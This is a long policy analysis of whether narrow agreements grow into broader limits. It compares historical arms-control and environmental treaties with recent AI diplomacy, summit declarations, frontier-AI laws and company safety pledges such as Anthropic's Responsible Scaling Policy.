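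The Chemical Weapons Convention can be traced to the earlier Biological Weapons Convention, whose Article IX promised further negotiations on chemical weapons. Both treaties came out of the same Geneva conference, and the later one's preamble, in the copy published by NTI, names Article IX. It is less clear how much Article IX helped bring the later treaty about. OPCW calls it significant for later efforts but doesn't include it among the things that gave the talks momentum. Those include better relations between the superpowers, the gassing of the Iraqi town of Halabja in 1988, fear of chemical attack during the Gulf War, and a US-Soviet deal to destroy most of their chemical weapons. The promise in Article IX probably kept the subject on the agenda, so that a negotiating group and a draft were ready when political conditions changed.

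The chemical weapons ban was slow to arrive, but there is only weak evidence that splitting it from the biological weapons ban delayed it, as objectors had warned. The obstacles in 1970 were inspection and deterrence, and a joint treaty would have faced both. The United States insisted until very late in the negotiations on keeping the right to retaliate with chemical weapons if attacked with them. A joint treaty would most likely have left both biological and chemical weapons legal for another two decades.

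The split had another drawback, which the objectors mentioned less. The biological treaty was quick to negotiate partly because it had no inspections, and it still has none. Tuzmukhamedov's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* notes that no member had proposed an amendment by 2021 and that a long effort to add a verification protocol failed. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons program for years after ratifying the treaty, as Russia admitted in 1992. The chemical treaty, which took much longer to negotiate, created an inspectorate that had carried out more than 5,500 inspections by 2016.

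So the narrow agreement helped widen the set of banned weapons but did not become stricter itself. AI pledges that leave out verification because the subject seems easy could follow the same pattern. If governments later need inspectors, they may have to negotiate a new agreement on a harder subject to get them, as they did here.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

In May 1996 governments revised the rules on landmines in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. The new rules were weak. They required mines to be detectable, and mines laid outside fenced and guarded areas to destroy or deactivate themselves, but countries could take up to nine more years to meet some of these requirements. Campaigners, who had been asking for a complete ban since 1992, were openly disappointed.

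Five months later, at a conference in Ottawa, Canada's foreign minister Lloyd Axworthy invited every willing government to return within about a year to sign a ban. Negotiators finished the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when the others refused. In December, 122 countries signed the treaty.

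The weak rules did not block a ban, but they did little to bring one about. The new treaty came from a different forum and did not build on the 1996 text. If the earlier agreement helped at all, it was because governments saw that consensus would produce nothing better and decided to try elsewhere. The campaign for a ban was already strong and might well have succeeded anyway.

Moving the landmine negotiations out of the first forum reduced participation. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all stayed out of the resulting ban but later accepted the weaker 1996 rules. That narrower agreement still does some good because it is the only one of the two that applies to those countries. The ban has also lost members. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they would leave it, citing the threat from Russia.

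A group of willing countries could ban landmines without the major powers because each country's ban saves lives on its own territory. But a treaty limiting frontier AI would work poorly without the United States and China, which would go on building the systems it was meant to restrict.

With cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, the strong agreement came first. In 2008 more than a hundred governments adopted a treaty banning nearly all of them, but the United States, Russia and China again stayed out. These and other countries then discussed a milder protocol in the UN forum. A November 2011 draft would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980, but it would have allowed newer ones that met certain technical standards and let countries delay some of the restrictions for years.

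The United States argued that the protocol would bind countries that held most of the world's stocks and had no intention of joining the ban. It would also have outlawed a large part of the American stockpile at once. About fifty governments, many of them members of the 2008 treaty, rejected the draft, and it failed for lack of consensus. They objected that a second treaty allowing weapons the first had banned would make them respectable again, and that states had never before adopted a humanitarian rule weaker than an existing one.

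Supporters of a strong rule on cluster bombs rejected a weak one because they expected others to cite it. Their fear was reasonable, because a government accused of using the weapons could have answered that it complied with international law. But the refusal left the largest holders with no specific limits on the weapons. Whether it was the right choice depends on how much the stigma against cluster bombs restrains countries outside the ban, which nobody has measured well.

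### Air pollution in Europe

The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution is the clearest environmental case of growth besides the ozone treaty. Scandinavian scientists had shown that sulfur from other countries' chimneys was acidifying their lakes. The convention itself, which 32 countries and the European Community signed, set no figures for emissions. It is a framework convention, and its members later added eight protocols:

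| Year | Subject | Main commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Monitoring | Shared funding for a measuring network |
| 1985 | Sulfur | Cut of 30 percent from the 1980 level by 1993 |
| 1988 | Nitrogen oxides | Freeze, in most cases at the 1987 level |
| 1991 | Volatile organic compounds | Cut of 30 percent for most members |
| 1994 | Sulfur | Different targets for each country |
| 1998 | Heavy metals | Limits on lead, cadmium and mercury |
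| 1998 | Persistent organic pollutants | Bans or limits on listed chemicals |
| 1999 | Several pollutants together | National ceilings, revised in 2012 to add fine particles |

The convention passes the growth test on scope and stringency. It also passes the tracing test, because the same body negotiated every protocol. It is much less certain what would have happened without it. Ten countries had publicly promised the 30 percent sulfur cut in 1984, before the protocol existed, and Britain, the United States and Poland did not join. For many members, then, the first limit recorded what they already meant to do. Emissions later fell substantially, but power stations were also switching from coal to gas, heavy industry in eastern Europe was collapsing, and the European Union was passing its own laws.

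The early agreement's most convincing contribution was monitoring. Its network calculated how much of each country's pollution fell on each neighbor, and the 1994 protocol used such figures, along with estimates of how much acid local soils and lakes could absorb, to set separate targets for each country. But the biggest political change came from West Germany's discovery in 1982 that its own forests were dying, which led it to support the sulfur limits it had resisted. Reports of AI incidents might change a government's position in the same way, but only if they showed harm to that government's own interests.

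### How typical are these cases?

The treaties above were selected for their different outcomes, so they can't be used to estimate how often narrow treaties lead to broader limits. That would require a list of treaties chosen without regard to what followed them.

The closest source for pollution is the International Environmental Agreements Database, which the political scientist Ronald Mitchell runs at the University of Oregon. It holds more than 1,300 multilateral agreements and groups them into "lineages", each consisting of an original treaty and its later protocols and amendments. The database alone does not show what share of treaties governments strengthened, because an amendment may only change a budget or a meeting date. Counting entries would also exaggerate how common growth is. If one treaty out of ten has 15 amendments and the others have none, the average is 1.5 amendments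 per treaty, even though nine treaties never changed. No published count appears to separate stricter limits from administrative changes across the whole collection. The 37 regimes that Young cites were scored on whether they changed behavior, not on whether their limits became stricter.

Without a count, people reason from the treaties they have heard of, which can mislead them. Suppose governments sign 200 narrow treaties and later strengthen 20 of them. Historians find growth interesting, so they cover 15 of those 20 but only 15 of the other 180. Someone who read all 30 histories would conclude that half of narrow treaties are later strengthened, when the true figure is 10 percent.

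Famous cases also distort judgments about causes. Suppose that 18 of the 20 strengthened treaties had a clause requiring regular reviews. This looks like the secret of their success until someone checks the others and finds the clause in 135 of those 180. Then

with a review clause: 18 / (18 + 135) ≈ 12 percent were strengthened

without one: 2 / (2 + 45) ≈ 4 percent were strengthened

If the clause caused treaties to grow, it would still be worth including, but a treaty that included it would most probably not grow. Studying only the treaties that grew doesn't show what percentage of treaties grow with the clause or without it.

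Narrow treaties that block stronger measures are especially likely to escape notice. When a treaty is expanded, later texts document the change, but historians seldom write about a stronger treaty that was never made. CORSIA is a well-documented exception because the European Union had already passed the stronger law. Agreements that neither led to broader limits nor blocked them may also be overlooked, since there is little to write about them. These gaps in the record make narrow treaties seem more likely to lead to broader limits than they are.

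Whether a narrow treaty seems to have led to broader limits also depends on how long after signing it is judged. Ten years after it opened for signature, the biological treaty had led to a working group but no chemical ban, and the partial test ban had led to hundreds of underground explosions. Both did eventually lead to broader treaties, after 21 and 33 years. If an AI agreement took that long to widen, the broader limits would arrive after developers had built the systems they were supposed to limit, so a useful base rate for AI would count only treaties that governments strengthened within a few years. Among the cases here, the London revisions to the Montreal Protocol and the landmine ban meet that standard, though the landmine ban did so by leaving out the most powerful states.

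## What have narrow AI agreements between governments led to so far?

Governments endorsed general principles for AI through the OECD in 2019, but the US-China talks on AI and the international AI summits began only in 2023. Both have had far less time than the 21 years between the biological and chemical weapons treaties, but their subjects have already changed a good deal. The US-China talks have moved from nuclear weapons to military decisions in general. The summits took up danger thresholds for frontier models in 2024 and dropped them in 2025.

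### From Lima to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start a government dialogue on AI, and officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University in Shanghai. When the two presidents met in Lima that November, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had already made much the same promise in 2022, in a paper for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so only China's commitment was new.

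The dialogue had no second round for more than two years. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned session as the first under Trump. The session took place in September as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

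During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a further exchange in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Trump dislikes the phrase "artificial intelligence", and his administration now says "super intelligence" for the technology in general. The name therefore doesn't show that the talks are about limiting what researchers normally call "superintelligence", a system far more capable than people at almost everything. The White House said that Xi had agreed to the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text,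 quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

In a speech on November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised expectations before the next summit. He expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced AI models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad.

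Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). He also said AI's bad elements needed careful management. In an NBC interview reported by BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he said he and Xi favored at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed what the minimum would be. The next day Bessent announced on CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made by AI.

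| Date | What the two governments agreed | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments, in writing |
| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue | Both governments, in writing |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions made by AI | Bessent, in a television interview |

### What Beijing published about Shenzhen

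The Chinese account of the meeting contains no military pledge. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and always keep it under human control. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report, republished by China's internet regulator, adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Neither version mentions weapons, the incident channel or the dialogue.

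Xi may have accepted a specific commitment on military AI that Beijing preferred not to publish. Or he may have repeated his general line about human control, and Bessent may have described what that would mean for armed forces. The second seems more likely, because Xi's published words come close to such a pledge without making one, and because China did publish the nuclear commitment in 2024. Either way, the United States would have trouble holding China to a promise that China has never stated. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on November 28 that neither government had explained how the pledge would work.

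It is also unclear whether the November dialogue took place. The talks were still due on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The presidents discussed AI two days later, and either government could count that as the promised exchange of views. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting of officials or an exchange of testing methods. They did agree in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their relationship, which might include AI. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

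### How the US-China agreements do on the four tests

On the growth test, only scope has clearly increased. It has widened from one decision, nuclear launch, to military decisions in general, or to decisions about major operations if Bessent's narrower version is correct. Participation has stayed at two countries. Stringency has not increased, since none of the agreements includes inspections, penalties or a limit on developing AI. The broader agreement is also less well documented, since it rests on one official's recollection, whereas both governments published the sentence on nuclear launch.

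The wider pledge may require very little. Bessent said that a human must be "involved", but an officer who approves an operation and then lets software choose a thousand targets could meet that standard. A Pentagon directive first issued in 2012 already called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous weapons. American commanders could therefore probably keep Bessent's version of the pledge without changing their practices.

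The later agreements can be traced only weakly to the 2024 pledge. Later statements repeat the idea of human control, but no later text amends or builds on the pledge. Different officials also ran the talks, with diplomats and national security staff meeting in Geneva in 2024, and Bessent and China's vice premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade negotiations, preparing the 2026 agreements. The first dialogue left no standing body for the second to use.

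The trade channel has advantages, since its negotiators meet often and report to people close to both presidents. But they now discuss AI alongside tariffs, rare earths and soybeans, and the current tariff truce expires in January 2027. If the trade talks collapse, the AI dialogue could stop for reasons unrelated to AI.

So far, officials have not cited narrow agreements as a reason to avoid broader limits. Trump rejected strong regulation in the same week as the military pledge, but he argued that it would stifle the technology. When a reporter asked in September whether the U.S.-China dialogue was an adequate framework for governing AI worldwide, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Bessent said before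 Shenzhen that the two countries would need to manage new kinds of risk as the technology advanced. His remark is weak evidence that narrow agreements lead to broader ones, because CORSIA's supporters also promised improvement at the start.

The pledges do not seem to have displaced any broader limits that the two governments would otherwise have adopted. Prominent figures in technology and politics had been calling for stricter regulation in the weeks before the September summit, but neither government had proposed frontier limits. Trump was already reluctant to add safeguards in September, before anyone had announced the military pledge, because he wanted to preserve the American lead, so he would presumably have opposed frontier limits in November even without the pledge.

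These agreements therefore seem to have neither led to limits on frontier AI nor blocked them. This is less certain for the 2026 agreements, which are only weeks or months old, than for the nuclear pledge, which is two years old.

### Confidence-building or cheap talk?

Lonergan compares the September measures to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War. She does not count them as arms control, because they leave both countries free to innovate and do not change the balance of power between them. Bessent described the incident channel as a move toward transparency between the two leading AI powers. China has its own reasons to want such transparency, having warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could lead to miscalculation and escalation.

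The Cold War provides one good example of narrow agreements leading to broader limits. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 asked states to give 21 days' notice of military exercises with more than 25,000 troops, but compliance was voluntary. In Stockholm in 1986, the same states lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops, doubled the notice to 42 days and accepted inspections that a host could not refuse. In 1990 the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed a treaty that limited their tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe.

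Each of those steps concerned conventional forces, so what governments learned from one was useful for the next. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 probably mattered more than the earlier notices, since Soviet leaders before him had resisted inspections. The process took 15 years. The AI equivalent would be an incident channel that grew into regular reports on large training runs, then visits to data centers, and finally a cap. The military pledge fits less easily into such a sequence because it produces no information the other side could check.

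The record of crisis channels between the United States and China is less encouraging for an AI incident channel, which would be of little use if it closed in a crisis. China suspended several sets of military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. American officials have tended to see a hotline as a tool for the worst moments, while China has withdrawn contact when relations are bad.

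Even an open channel would have to deal with lies. Suppose that AI agents based in one country break into important computers in the other on ten occasions, four times by accident and six times on their government's orders. After every accident, the responsible government calls to explain. After three of the six attacks, it also calls and pretends that there was an accident. A government that receives a call should then believe it with probability

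4 / (4 + 3) ≈ 57 percent

compared with 40 percent before the phone rang. A warning that arrives before the victim has noticed anything is more convincing, since an attacker who sent one would lose the advantage of surprise. If only one attack in six came with an early warning, and every accident did, the figure would rise to 4 / (4 + 1), or 80 percent. The channel would therefore work best with a rule that each side report an incident within hours of discovering it. EconoTimes reported that public statements do not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

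The less charitable reading is that the pledges require governments to give up nothing and let leaders claim to have acted. A good deal of evidence supports this. No government is known to have wanted AI to launch nuclear weapons by itself, so a pledge against it reveals little about whoever makes it. Bessent also listed the military pledge among the main achievements of Trump's Asian trip before either side had defined it. However, if both leaders had mainly wanted credit, China would have had good reason to announce the pledge too. Its silence suggests that the Chinese government either had not agreed to those terms or saw some disadvantage in admitting that it had, perhaps because of its plans for a war over Taiwan.

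Each reading may be right about a different agreement. A staffed channel with a reporting deadline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding even if it never led to limits. The military pledge means little in practice until the two governments write it down. A written definition of a major military operation, in both languages, would be good evidence that they meant the pledge.

### The AI summits

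The international AI summits at first focused mainly on frontier models. In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England and declared that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration committed governments to little beyond studying the risks together and meeting again.

| Summit | Signatories of the main government text | Subject |
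|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Risks from frontier models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60, including China, without the US and Britain | Access, jobs, energy use |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80, including the US and China | Spreading the benefits of AI |

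The ministers who met in Seoul went further than the Bletchley signatories by agreeing to work on thresholds at which a model would pose severe risks without safeguards, for example by helping terrorists to make biological weapons or by evading human oversight. They wanted proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. These thresholds would not themselves be limits, but governments would need to agree on them before they could set limits based on capability. At that point, six months after Bletchley, each agreement seemed to be leading to a stronger one.

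The Paris statement contained no thresholds. France had renamed the safety summit an "action" summit and gave more attention to investment and access. The US refused to sign, and its vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his speech there. Britain also refused, but for nearly the opposite reason. It said the text did not deal adequately with national security or give enough practical clarity on global governance. India then renamed the event an "impact" summit, and the New Delhi text was mostly about economic development and wider access to AI. Its commitments were voluntary.

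Participation roughly tripled between 2023 and 2026, while the one step toward stricter rules disappeared. These changes are probably connected. Many of the countries that joined later have no frontier developers and care more about getting access to AI than about limiting a few American and Chinese companies. The Montreal Protocol also had to attract developing countries, but its members offered them money and extra time to comply, without changing what the treaty covered.

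There is little sign that Bletchley blocked anything stronger. The thresholds lost their main supporters when Trump replaced Biden and France took over as host, and by then governments were more worried about falling behind in AI. The Seoul meeting may have made it easier to drop the idea, because 16 companies promised there to set thresholds for their own models, which gave governments a reason to wait. Some of the early work survived. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, still leads the scientific report on AI safety that governments commissioned at Bletchley. Britain and the United States kept the testing institutes they created around the same time, though both dropped "safety" from the names in 2025.

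### The Council of Europe convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence was the first binding international treaty on AI, whereas the summit declarations are not treaties. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member countries that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed that day. As a framework convention, it is broad in scope and its requirements are light. Parties must ensure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout its life cycle.

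It also has three exemptions that matter for frontier limits. It does not cover national defense. A member need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still respect international law. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The convention regulates how organizations use AI on people but barely limits the building of more powerful systems. If a company trains a very capable model, the convention usually does not apply while the model remains in the laboratory, and it does not apply if the company supplies the model to an army. If a welfare office buys the same model to decide who receives benefits, however, the government must make sure that applicants can challenge the result.

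The convention's scope narrowed as governments negotiated. The United States and some other countries wanted to leave private companies out, while the EU wanted to include them. Under the compromise, each member must address the risks from companies but can choose to do so by applying the convention's principles to them or by other measures. The negotiators gave up uniform rules to keep the United States and other non-European countries involved.

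The treaty is unlikely to block broader limits, but it is not very likely to lead to them either. Article 22 preserves each member's right to give wider protection, so a government could adopt limits on frontier AI without breaking the treaty. Members will meet regularly and can propose amendments, but an amendment takes effect only once every member has accepted it, so a single government could keep the defense exemption in place indefinitely. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a two-thirds majority can tighten limits for everyone.

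### The United Nations panel and dialogue

Guo's answer in September, that the UN should be the main channel, reflects a lasting disagreement. The American delegation told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected centralized control and global governance of AI by international bodies. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) described the same contrast in Shenzhen. China has its own reasons to prefer the UN. It can count on many developing countries there, and no one there is close to proposing a cap on Chinese training runs.

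The UN's work on AI has grown mainly through new institutions. In September 2024 its members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. The General Assembly worked out the details in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly summary of the evidence. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. It scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

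This sequence passes the tracing test better than anything the United States and China have done, because each step fulfilled a promise made in the previous one. Yet no step has added an obligation to restrict AI. The panel's reports must be relevant to policy without recommending any particular policy, and its mandate covers only non-military AI.

The panel somewhat resembles the expert panels of the Montreal Protocol, which gave governments a shared account of the problem and their options. But the UN's AI experts report to a dialogue that cannot turn their findings into binding limits, as the Montreal Protocol's meeting could within months, and the country with the most advanced developers voted against their appointment. Their work could still become useful quickly if governments ever decided to negotiate limits, much as the draft text on chemical weapons was ready when the Cold War ended.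 Military AI would need another forum, and the two leading powers now discuss it only in their own dialogue, where China has yet to confirm the latest pledge.

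## Do company pledges and narrow AI laws lead to binding limits?

AI companies have promised more than governments have yet agreed with each other. Since 2023 they have pledged to test their models, publish safety plans and, in the strongest cases, stop developing any model they could not make safe. Several legislatures have since required safety plans by law. But the company best known for promising to stop withdrew that promise in February 2026.

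### Why companies regulate themselves

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain voluntary restraint by companies as a way to prevent a law. People who want a law have to inform themselves, organize and lobby, and they will do so only if the law would improve matters enough to be worth the effort. Companies can therefore prevent the law by doing part of what it would require.

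Suppose pollution does 100 units of harm, a law would cut this to 40, and campaigning for the law would cost the public 30. The public campaigns, because bearing 40 + 30 = 70 is better than bearing 100. But if the companies first voluntarily cut the harm to 65, the public is better off not campaigning. The companies also gain if the voluntary cut costs them less than the law would have. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* sets out conditions under which nobody is worse off, once the costs of influencing policy are included.

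The more serious the threat of a law, the more companies must do to prevent it. If campaigning cost 50, a law would leave the public bearing 90 in total, so companies could prevent it by cutting the public's burden from 100 to just under 90. Maxwell and colleagues tested this prediction on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Companies released less when membership rose, which supports the theory's claim that they respond to the threat. This does not show that the cuts prevented any laws, though survey experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that voluntary programs reduce demand for laws.

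The example ends well only if the public knows how much harm remains. Voters can't easily judge the risk of an AI catastrophe, and the companies have most of the evidence, so a very small step might satisfy voters. Companies can also undo a voluntary step once the threat of regulation has passed.

Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, considers the possibility that governments turn to voluntary agreements, a weak tool, when political opposition has already ruled out a tax. Such an agreement doesn't displace a law, but from outside it looks the same as one that does, because in both cases there is a modest pledge and no law.

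### From pledges to laws

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would have their models tested before release, guard them against theft and report on the models' abilities. They said the commitments would last until regulations on the same issues came into force, which formally made the pledge a step toward law. The pledge did not limit how capable a model could be.

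The 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 went further. Each promised to publish a safety framework naming the risks it would consider intolerable and the safeguards it would apply before a model reached them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below the company's threshold. This was a conditional limit on development, although each company chose its own threshold and judged whether a model had crossed it. Anthropic had published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI.

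The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that don't sign the code must still meet the Act's requirement. Signatories write a framework, set criteria for acceptable risk, and go ahead with a model only if they judge that the model meets those criteria.

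California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. But it can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from 2027.

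| Step | Legally binding? | Strongest condition on building or releasing a model |
|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | No | Testing before release |
| Seoul, 2024 | No | No development if risks exceed the company's own threshold |
| EU Act and code, 2025 | The Act is; signing the code is optional | Signatories proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable |
| SB 53, 2025 | Yes | None beyond the company's own framework |
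| RAISE, 2025 | Yes, from 2027 | None beyond the company's own framework |

Both states had considered something stronger. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The RAISE Act contained a similar ban when New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban. Company frameworks may have made it easier for the governors to reject these bans by giving them something milder to require. Newsom's stated objection, though, was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them.

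The chain does well on the tracing test. Anthropic (2026) says in a post about its own framework that the principles behind such frameworks informed all three laws. The company has an interest in saying so, but Williams and Freund agree. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also finds an emerging consensus on requiring companies to adopt and publish frameworks. The pledges seem to have made the laws easier to pass, because legislators were asking leading developers for a document those developers already had.

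For the same reason, the laws changed less than you would expect from how many there are. They apply to companies that never made a pledge, and they make it risky to lie. But the American laws require each company to have a plan while still letting it decide what the plan says about stopping.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

The original version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy "implicitly" required the company to pause training if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures, according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped this requirement. The company kept its existing safeguards and said it would maintain them whatever its competitors did, but it turned more demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop a government from stealing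 a model, into recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still provides for delaying a highly capable model if the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also provides for delay if all competitors that have such a model, or soon will, have contained the risk of catastrophe and Anthropic has not yet matched them. It makes no promise to delay in a close race against careless rivals, when a pause would do the company the most harm and is perhaps most needed. That may be the usual situation, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

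Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet.

Anthropic also said that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave unclear results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but it was unsure whether it had crossed one, and governments had shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth.

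Williams and Freund point out that the old promise was never absolute, because from the start a footnote allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency. The second version of the policy widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They blame the company for letting people believe the promise was firmer than it was. But they came to prefer an honest retreat to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept, partly because the new policy requires regular public reports on risk. They also worry that other companies will copy the retreat without the reports.

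Other critics are harsher. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published in November 2026 as the company prepared to go public, accuses it of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The February change did weaken the pledges, but "quietly" is unfair because Anthropic announced the change and explained it at length.

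I find the collective action argument convincing, and it is a reason to doubt that pledges will grow into limits. If stopping alone would do a company too much harm, it will keep a promise to stop only until the promise starts to harm it. Williams and Freund reasonably conclude that Anthropic should push harder for regulation. SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks but did nothing to prevent Anthropic's retreat. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document, and the law would have let it revise that too.

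In November 2026 Anthropic delayed a model, though it had not promised to. Amodei announced that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied by January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days when the new model is significantly more powerful.

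The gap between 14 days and 60 or 90 is a fair measure of how much delay one company thinks it can accept alone. Amodei's request for a law also fits poorly with the theory that companies restrain themselves to avoid one. A developer that already waits has a reason to want its rivals to wait too. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the proposals as a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably a deal with China.

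### Another pledge at the White House

AI companies made new pledges when the threat of regulation returned. In September 2026, after a run of security incidents involving AI, six companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They promised internal controls on their models, outside audits and a board committee to review progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the commitment "morally binding" and that no one announced any means of enforcing it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it as a start.

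The accord has since become more specific. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reported that on December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for the accord's four main goals. The companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31, and Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. The accord remains nonbinding, and none of these goals limits development.

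Trump already opposed federal legislation, so the accord looks more like the weak tool Lyon describes than a pledge that stopped a law. It also hasn't visibly reduced demand for a law, since members of Congress proposed their strongest AI bills within about ten weeks of the signing. Those bills might have been even stronger without the accord, but there is no evidence of that in the record.

### Floors, maximums and preemption

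A modest federal law can help or hinder stricter state laws, depending on whether it includes a clause that preempts them. Suppose Congress gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, as California does, while New York requires a report within 72 hours. If the federal law sets only a minimum standard, companies covered by New York's law must still report within 72 hours. If it preempts stricter state rules, New York's deadline is void and no state can require a report in less than 15 days.

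The 2025 attempts to block state AI laws offered almost nothing in return. Republicans put a ten-year freeze on state AI rules into a budget bill. Amodei publicly opposed it and asked for federal transparency rules instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The Senate removed the freeze by a vote of 99 to 1. Supporters then failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defense bill, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so SB 53 stayed in force.

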